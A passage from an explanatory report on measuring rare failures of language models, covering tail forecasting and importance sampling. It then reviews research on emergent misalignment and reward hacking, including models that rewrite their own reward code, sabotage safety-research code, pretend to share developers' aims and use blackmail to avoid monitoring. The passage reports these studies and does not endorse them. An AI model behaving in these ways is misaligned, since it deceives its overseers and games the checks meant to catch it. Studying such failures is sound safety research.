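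The last condition is that failures depend only weakly on one another. This condition enters Christiano's formula through *ρ*, although the formula doesn't require it explicitly because it allows for the worst possible sequence of inputs. Deleting a database does little harm if the backups work but a great deal if an earlier mistake has damaged them, so an analyst who estimates the harm of each failure assuming everything else works will set *ρ* too low. Failures also become dependent when companies share a model, which matters to anyone who adds up small losses as an insurer does.

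| Condition | What it allows | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded loss per decision | Developers can judge the system by its average performance | A single action that destroys something irreplaceable, such as a command that erases data and backups together |
| Correction faster than damage | Developers can wait for new kinds of error to appear and then retrain | Damage that is complete before anyone notices, a very large number of decisions between retrainings, or a system that interferes with its own retraining |
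| Stable relation between typical and extreme behaviour | Developers can improve everyday performance without examining the extremes again each time | Wider permissions, unfamiliar inputs, hidden triggers, or other changes in the system between testing and use |
| Weak dependence between failures | Analysts can estimate the cost of each failure separately and add the results | One model in use at many companies, a fault that several safeguards share, or an early failure that makes later ones more costly |

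## Whether ordinary testing can yield the probability of rare failures

If a developer sees no failures in 10,000 tests, the rule of three implies only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate the rate more precisely without running billions of tests. Their methods rely on language models normally picking words at random, with probabilities that a tester can estimate or, with enough access to the model, read directly. The tester can therefore estimate how likely a failure was even in a test where none occurred.

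In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the *elicitation probability* of a fixed query as the chance that it makes the model produce a given unwanted behaviour.

This method is useful when the risk is spread over many queries, but nearly useless when a few queries carry all of it. The imaginary coding assistant deletes a customer's data once in ten million tasks, and that rate could arise in either way. Suppose that one task in 10,000 is risky, and that the assistant deletes data on 0.1% of its attempts at a risky task. Makers who test 10,000 tasks then have about a 63% chance of including a risky one. A single attempt at it would almost certainly go well, but they would find the danger if they ran it several thousand times or calculated the probability of the deletion command. Now suppose that one task in ten million causes a deletion every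 time and that all other tasks are perfectly safe. The overall rate is the same, but the 10,000 tasks have only a 0.1% chance of including the dangerous one, and every other task has an elicitation probability of zero.

### Extreme value theory

Engineers who design a sea wall may have fifty years of records and need the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics for such problems. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the largest of *n* independent values from one distribution. This maximum usually grows with *n*, so statisticians shift and rescale it. If the rescaled maximum then settles into a stable pattern of variation, that pattern belongs to one of three families:

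| Family | Chance that the rescaled maximum is at most *x* | Typical tail of the original values | How the maximum grows with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−*e*^(−*x*)) | Thinner than any power law, as in the normal and exponential distributions | Slowly, for example with the logarithm of *n* |
| Fréchet | exp(−*x*^(−*α*)), for *x* above 0 | A power law with exponent *α* | In proportion to *n*^(1/*α*) |
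| Weibull | exp(−(−*x*)^*α*), for *x* below 0 | Ends at a fixed upper limit | Towards the limit |

The choice of distribution family greatly affects the expected size of the largest losses. In the two loss distributions described at the start, the largest of a million losses will be around 20,000 dollars with the exponential tail and around 10 million dollars with the heavy tail.

The theorem depends only on the upper tail of the distribution, because the largest of a million values almost always comes from there. An analyst can therefore fit a simple curve to the highest values and discard the rest. In the Gumbel case, the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a high level is roughly a straight line when plotted against that level, and the analyst can extend the line. Ordinary values mainly determine the shape of a curve fitted to the whole sample, and a small misfit among them can become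 a huge error far out in the tail.

This leaves the analyst with very few observations. The sample also has to reach far enough into the tail for the limiting pattern to hold, which is hard to confirm from the sample itself.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Jones's team, most of them at Anthropic, applied this theory to elicitation probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score:

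$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The inner logarithm turns a probability between 0 and 1 into a positive number once its sign is reversed, and the outer one spreads those numbers over the whole number line. Any score on the line therefore corresponds to a valid probability. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries with a score above *ψ*. If the scores have a tail of the Gumbel kind, then for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

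where *a* is negative. The score that only one query in *n* exceeds is the value of *ψ* for which *S*(*ψ*) = 1/*n*, which gives

$$Q(n) \approx -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

So each time *n* grows tenfold, the score rises by the same amount. Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend the line to a larger number of queries and convert the result back into a probability.

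A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that the most dangerous 1% of test queries start at an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% at one in 10,000:

| Queries | Lowest elicitation probability in the group | −ln *p* | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10^−6 | 13.8 | −2.63 | Measured |
| Top 0.1% | 10^−4 | 9.2 | −2.22 | Measured |
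| Top 0.01% | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 | Forecast |
| Top 0.001% | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 | Forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 at each step, which is the same as dividing −ln *p* by 1.5. A test of about 1,000 queries would probably never have produced a harmful answer, yet it can be used to forecast that the worst query in 100,000 will draw one about once in 60 attempts. Extending the trend in the raw probabilities instead, by multiplying by 100 at each step, would give forecasts of 1% and then 100%.

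Jones and colleagues had no proof that the scores would follow the Gumbel pattern. They argued partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. They expected a similar line because keeping the worst of a growing number of queries is, like training, a kind of optimisation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

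In their main experiment, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. The researchers measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to respond to each query with a particular harmful statement. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. For comparison, they made the same forecasts with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores in each test set.

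The tail method's estimates were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), and the log-normal method's by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). The tail method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An underestimate may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The average error was 50-fold, but 72% of the tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, and a developer with a single test set could not easily tell whether its forecast was one of these. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error of the tail method by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but that of the log-normal method by only 0.08.

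The gap was wider when the researchers forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a level, such as 50%, that almost none had reached in testing. The tail method's average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the log-normal method's was 3.7. The log-normal method's error grew with more data, from 3.3 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 4.0 with 1,000. This is probably because most of the extra queries are ordinary ones, which make the fitted curve depend more on the middle of the distribution.

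Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each of *n* queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, even though no single query is likely to cause one. Researchers have seen the same effect in their data. Looking only for queries that reliably break a model would miss this risk.

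In another experiment, the researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as an order to act as a medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Both methods did much better here, with an average error on single questions of 0.06 orders of magnitude for the tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal. When the answers to ten questions were combined into one measure, the two methods performed about equally well. The researchers acknowledged that a model's answers to these questions may not match what it would do in a real task.

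All of these forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This assumption will often fail, because attackers adjust their queries to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues think extending the line to billions of queries would work, but they couldn't test this. The extended line would be wrong if another mechanism came to dominate beyond the tested range, as in the theory of dragon-kings. A model with a hidden trigger would be an extreme case, since its ordinary queries might show no upward trend.

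### Importance sampling

Small elicitation probabilities take many samples to measure. To estimate a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10%, a tester would need about a million answers to the same query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence, but that probability excludes every other way of giving the same harmful information.

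*Importance sampling* is an older statistical technique that reduces the cost. The tester draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model under test gives answer *x*, *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model gives it, and *h*(*x*) a verdict that is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The probability of a harmful answer from the model under test is then

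$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>k</sub>* are answers from the altered model. The ratio *p*/*q* is a weight that cancels the alteration. It works only if the altered model can give every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose a model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times. There is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples will include no harmful answer. Now suppose an altered model makes each harmful answer 5,000 times more likely, so that half its answers are harmful. Among 500 of its answers, about 250 are harmful, and each is weighted by 1/5,000 to correct for the increase. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

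The method can give very inaccurate estimates if the alteration affects different kinds of harm unevenly. Suppose that the original model can be harmful in two ways, *A* and *B*, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The altered model does *A* half the time but *B* only once in a million. Nearly every set of 500 samples will contain no *B*, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About one set in 2,000 will contain a *B* with a weight of 50, and the estimate will be about a thousand times too high. Almost every individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the average over many repetitions is right. The makers of the imaginary coding assistant had the same problem when they tried to measure its average cost.

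In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used the technique on five fairly small models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. They first asked each model 313 harmful questions, without any trick to get round its safeguards. They took one *greedy* answer to each, in which the model always chooses the most probable next piece of text, and then 10,000 answers generated with the usual random sampling.

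| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B counts every question that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, even if the other 9,999 were refusals, so it doesn't mean that the model usually gives harmful answers. The figure shows that a single greedy answer is weak evidence of whether a model can fail on a question. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on greedy answers but ended ten percentage points apart.

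Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Needing fewer answers also made it practical to test how much the wording of a question matters. They had another model rephrase 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. Some rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This casts doubt on the local generalisation assumption of Plaut and colleagues, under which similar inputs carry similar risks, because a model may treat two questions that mean the same to a person very differently.

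The probabilities for individual questions can be used in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the prediction was close. This was an easier test than predicting the worst case on a new topic would be, because a random split puts rewordings of the same question in both groups.

They compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so the smallest probability they could check was about one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of about five in a trillion, and the samples can't confirm those. The technique also requires access to the model's weights and an automated judge to label the answers. The judge's mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million, but the judge wrongly labels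 one in 100,000 harmless answers as harmful. Even with unlimited samples, the estimate would be about eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven would be the judge's errors.

### Other estimators and how they were checked

An estimate of a one-in-a-billion probability is hard to trust unless someone can find the true value another way. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure such a probability to within 10%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using events whose probabilities are easier to measure. Each event is the appearance of a given word or word fragment somewhere in a short passage written by a model. Before the model picks each piece of text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. Adding up the chosen word's probability at each step until the word appears gives an unbiased estimate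 of the chance that it appears at all. Runs in which the word never appears also contribute to the estimate.

These reference values let Yang and colleagues test importance sampling on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their version was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation needed to prepare the altered model. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across those events. Both models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the study used words as stand-ins for harmful behaviour.

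Their method needs a signal that guides the altered model towards the event. If the event is an agent obtaining extra permissions and then destroying data, they suggest guiding the model towards the delete command, which the event requires. If the guidance misses one of the ways the event can happen, the estimate may be far too low even though the usual diagnostic, which checks how evenly the weights are spread, shows no problem.

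*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used a technique from physics that doesn't require altering the model. It cuts a passage at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule for accepting or rejecting the change steers the passages towards extreme values of some score, and a later calculation corrects for the steering. The paper tested this on a tiny model that writes children's stories, with reading difficulty as the score. A tester needs only the model's text, but the score has to change by degrees, because one that is 0 until disaster and 1 afterwards would not show which changes bring a passage closer to disaster. When Yang's team applied the technique to events with known probabilities, it found none of the events rarer than about one in 100,000.

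Many of the hard-to-read passages consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, which no children's author would write, yet the model gave some of them a high probability. In typical stories, harder text was slightly less probable, so someone who knew only those stories would not have predicted this result. Even a model's harmless rare outputs can therefore follow a different pattern from its common ones.

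Rare events can also come from the inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random input would make a chosen word fragment the model's most likely next output. It tries importance sampling over inputs, with a search for inputs that produce the fragment, and extrapolation from the model's internal activity without finding such an input. The Alignment Research Center hopes to develop the second approach, but the first worked better. Yang and colleagues point out that the study's reference values are noisy because they rest on few observed events.

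Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also vary the input but need only the model's replies. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for replies that run on far too long and, in the open-weight models, for replies that repeat themselves endlessly. The method raises the threshold in stages. If one prompt in ten gives a reply above the first length limit, one in ten of those exceeds the next limit, and a fifth of those exceed the final one, the probability of exceeding the final limit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. At each stage the method generates new prompts close to those that passed the previous threshold. It therefore only has to measure how often fairly common events happen, and as few as 200 replies can be enough to estimate the probability of a rare one.

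A computer program generates these prompts from random numbers, and they don't resemble what people ask. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They contrast this approach with a method from OpenAI that simulates realistic conversations but is less precise when events are very rare.

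| Method | What varies | What the tester needs | How far the check reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries | An elicitation probability for each of 100 or more test queries | Deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one query | The model's weights and an automated judge | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to one query | The model's weights and a signal that guides the search | 1 in a billion, for the appearance of chosen words |
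| Dorman and colleagues | Answers to one query | The model's text and a graded score | No independent check in the far tail |
| Wu and Hilton | Random inputs | Access to the model's internals | Reference values with few observed events |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | The model's replies and a graded score | Probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts |

The methods that work on the largest commercial models are the least connected to real use or to very low probabilities. The best-verified estimates come from small models and harmless words. Angell and colleagues also limited their experiments to single questions and models that don't reason step by step before answering. A coding agent takes many actions in a changing environment, so a tester would also need to simulate that environment, and the simulation's accuracy would limit the estimate's accuracy.

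### Error rates and severity

All these methods estimate how often a predefined event occurs. They don't measure how harmful a model's errors are overall. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked whether models with the same error rate also make equally serious errors.

Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and had other language models score each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of half a point. A score of 0 means a correct answer, about 1 a slight imprecision and about 4 a confident invention, such as a court ruling that doesn't exist. The questions included traps, and the models got between 50% and 66% of them wrong. For each model, Wang fitted a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

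$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - bm$$

where *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*. If *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. A smaller *b* means that severe errors make up more of the total.

Among the 210 possible pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but values of *b* whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. On scores that Wang describes as a human consensus, the number was 85. The paper reports the size of the human scoring inconsistently, as 519 answers from 15 models in one place and 186,521 answers in another, so the count of 31 is safer to rely on.

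Wang's leading example is less convincing than the totals. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6% on the human scoring, but their values of *b* were 0.655 and 1.122. Wang's procedure sets the severity at which the tail begins separately for each model. In the full results from the automated judges, the tail begins at 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and at 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so the slopes describe different parts of the scale, which may explain some of the gap. When Wang used the same starting point for every model, between 22 and 38 pairs still differed if the tail began at 1.5, 2 or 2.5, but only 2 did if it began at 3. When errors scoring 3 or more were counted without fitting a curve, 58 pairs with similar error rates differed significantly. This is fair evidence that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are, though the number of affected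 pairs depends heavily on the method.

The automated judges were also unreliable. The average of two judges' scores had a reliability of 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On manual review, a third of the answers they had scored 2 deserved a lower score. The results also depend on the fine grading, since the ranking of models by *b* almost disappeared when Wang merged the levels into five.

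A more basic limit is that scores cannot exceed 4, so they cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Wang uses the term only for a decline slower than an exponential curve over the available levels. The score also measures how misleading an answer is, not what happens when somebody acts on it. An invented ruling would score the same whether it wasted a student's afternoon or sent an innocent person to prison. *ERRORQUAKE* can show that models differ in their mix of small and large errors, but not that a few errors cause most of the harm.

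Wang also tested whether minor errors can predict severe ones. He fitted the curve to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of errors scoring 3 or more on hard questions. The predicted ranking of the models correlated only weakly with the real one (0.44, against Wang's standard for success of 0.75). The prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for 4 of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. The slopes for easy and hard questions were about the same on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. The curve did not predict this increase because the easy questions contained no information about how much harder the others would be.

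Severe errors also seemed to be of a different type from mild ones. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to recall a fact correctly and none as inventions, while they classified 39% of the most severe errors as inventions. This is weak evidence of separate causes, because the scoring rules define the top of the scale as invention.

### Separate statistics from shared data

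Jones and colleagues had the same test queries available for both methods, but fitting a line to ten of the scores gave better forecasts than fitting a curve to all of them. This is good evidence that rare failures need separate statistics, at least for this type of problem. However, the ten scores came from a test of ordinary size, in which the behaviour may never have appeared, so a developer may not need a second set of data about disasters. The developer does need to record more than whether each test passed, because pass rates would not have shown the 74% of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B could fail or the differences in severity that Wang found.

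The shared data becomes less useful as real use moves away from the test. Wang's predictions failed when the questions became harder, and a coding assistant might change just as much when its users give it wider permissions. A successful forecast also doesn't show that common and rare failures have the same cause. A straight line in the tail describes how risk is spread over queries, and many different mechanisms could produce it.

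All the estimators also require someone to specify the unwanted behaviour beforehand, as a sentence, a judge's instructions or a score. The method of Li and colleagues covers kinds of failure that nobody has listed, but it does not account for their severity. A developer who used both kinds of method would still have no estimate of the probability of a very harmful failure that nobody has thought of.

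## Whether minor misbehaviour in trained models leads to serious misbehaviour

Forecasts of rare failures can be accurate even when nobody knows what causes them. Prevention is harder, because a developer who hopes to stop serious misbehaviour by correcting minor misbehaviour has to know how the two are connected. Suppose that a coding assistant sometimes rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes, and very occasionally sabotages a user's work. Three claims about these behaviours are easy to confuse:

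- *Cheating causes sabotage.* Success at cheating changes the assistant in a way that makes sabotage more likely. If its developers stop the cheating early, they prevent the sabotage.
- *Both have one cause*, such as a learned indifference to what users want. If the developers only lock the test files, the cheating stops but the sabotage may continue.
- *Cheating predicts sabotage.* Assistants that cheat more also sabotage more, for whatever reason. Developers can treat cheating as a warning, but they can't tell from this whether reducing it would help.

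AI researchers can come close to a controlled test of whether minor misbehaviour leads to serious misbehaviour by training copies of one model on different data and comparing the results. Nobody could do this with the Texas City refinery, because it would have meant running the refinery twice, once with its small accidents and once without.

### From flattery to tampering

Anthropic researchers ran an early experiment of this kind in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024). They trained a model using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model could raise its score by cheating, and each task allowed more serious cheating than the last. In an early task it could flatter a user's political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work.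 The researchers then tested the model on a task it had not been trained on, which gave it access to the code that calculated its score. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. A comparison model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never did so in 100,000 trials.

Training a model on minor cheating can lead to tampering, a more serious kind of cheating that the training never rewarded. When the researchers retrained the model not to cheat on the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop. They had arranged the tasks as steps towards tampering, which ordinary training might not do.

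### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a much larger jump. They *fine-tuned* language models, meaning they further trained finished models on a small, specialised set of examples. In these examples, an assistant answered programming requests with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

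*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a wider set of 48. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Two comparison groups helped to narrow down the cause. One group learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Since insecure code alone did not produce the effect, Betley's team suggested that the models generalised from the bad intentions that the original answers implied.

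Later work by Dubiński's team, which included some of the same researchers, weakened the comparison with the teaching examples. The team asked the usual questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data. For most models, the cue was an instruction to answer inside a code template. For models trained on the teaching examples, and for the secure-code models compared with them, the cue was a note that the question was for a class.

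| Model and training | Misaligned answers to plain questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near zero | Near zero |

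Mixing in harmless examples hid most of the misalignment without removing it. Training on harmless examples afterwards worked much better, though a little misalignment remained. The legitimate purpose did not fully prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1 either, although GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the same cue was only 0.3%.

The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who asked only questions without such cues would have approved nearly all of these models, although users of a coding agent would regularly supply the programming cue in their normal work.

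These experiments show that the choice of training data caused the serious misbehaviour. The same training could have produced both the insecure code and the praise of dictators, so the experiments do not show that the first leads to the second.

### Personas and distance from the training data

One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text, and that further training on bad examples pushes it towards imitating a bad one. This *persona* would then cause both the insecure code and the dangerous advice.

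Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched four open-weight models for patterns of activity that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened, and found some related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting a single pattern in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the reverse adjustment brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They traced the patterns to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

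Nadaf tested the idea on one model with 14 billion parameters. The model read the same passages after an introduction that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. The difference in internal activity between the two cases pointed in much the same directions for four unrelated subjects, including code. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing all activity along those directions. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding activity along the reckless directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

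This result is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it looks, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the harmful data taught. The result could reflect a shared cause, or the removal could simply have blocked learning from that data. Nadaf also found no sign in the model's answers that a legitimate purpose reduced misalignment. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version, the opposite of what Betley's results would suggest.

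*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) rejects the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. The researchers took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each question was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, models gave more malicious answers to the nearer questions. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero before fine-tuning. When the researchers instead instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

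The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes roughly halved misalignment on average. The researchers also compared the internal direction that best separated misaligned from aligned answers in different models. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

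Their measurements are somewhat rough. They reported averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which hide the variation between individual questions, and the automated judge's scores correlated only moderately with a human's (0.60). But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers.

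Under both explanations, a model's earlier training determines how far a bad lesson spreads, but they imply different responses from developers. If one persona is responsible, suppressing it might prevent many kinds of harm. If the harm depends on distance and format, developers have to know what bad data entered the training and test the situations that resemble it. The results so far suggest that different kinds of bad advice share a mechanism. It is unclear whether insecure code shares it, because Nadaf's results and those from Chicago support different answers.

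### Reward hacking

Betley's team wrote the bad behaviour into the training data. A model can also discover bad behaviour during reinforcement learning. One example is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a training or test measure in a way its designers did not intend. A coding model might write a program that ends before the tests have run, so that no test can fail.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated in those ways. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful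 goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) summarises three changes to training that Anthropic's researchers could use to stop reward hacking from leading to broader misbehaviour: preventing the hacking, adding safety training that covered a wide variety of situations, or using *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack but did not generalise to broader misbehaviour.

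This last result is the best evidence on how minor and serious misbehaviour are related. If cheating alone caused the sabotage, the model that cheated with permission should have become just as dangerous, but it did not. The harm seems to depend on how the training presents the cheating, much as people can bluff at poker without becoming dishonest at work.

However, inoculation can turn the training instruction into a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made those answers appropriate. When they repeated the instruction alongside unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6% if they had come from another model.

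Other groups have tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with models that anyone can download. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, succeeded with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a correct program would fail but a model could pass by cheating to earn the reward. A comparison group trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misaligned behaviour, including willingness to use blackmail to avoid being monitored and to invent evidence against a colleague. In five runs where the model learned to hack, the average ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also hacked, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

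Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model's answers then favoured hacking, and continued to do so in debate. After it learned to hack, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its favourable view of hacking did not prevent hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, so developers cannot rely on a model's stated views to predict how later training will affect it.

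Other replications found a weaker link. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. The models usually learned to hack, but the misalignment that followed varied from run to run. One of the most misaligned models had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six tests, but nearly 11 of those percentage points came from a single test, in which a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague and did so 65% of the time. The comparison model, trained with the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help, though the researchers agreed in an exchange with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error made this result hard to interpret.

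Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a larger variety of hackable programming tasks and gave them no hints. Both models learned to hack often, even on some kinds of task that were new to them, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But both scored about zero for misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by warning the model during training that hacking was terrible, but it kept hacking and its behaviour did not get worse in other ways.

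Both models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning like that of Betley's team, so neither was immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think the reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition. They acknowledge that they may not have trained the models for long enough, and that nearly all their tasks involved programming. One reader commented that several private attempts to produce misalignment from reward hacking had failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make the link look more reliable than it is.

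Minor misbehaviour is not enough to cause serious misbehaviour, because several models hacked constantly without misbehaving seriously. A shared cause fits the positive results better. If a model already associates cheating with malice, rewarding the cheating may strengthen both. Hacking did predict misalignment within the Llama experiment, where misalignment rose as hacking began and did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. It is a poor predictor across experiments, because models with hacking rates near 100% showed both high and low levels of misalignment, so a developer who knows only how often a model hacks can't tell how misaligned it is likely to be.

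### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Fears of serious misalignment usually assume that a failing model will work towards some goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent enough to look like that. They split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

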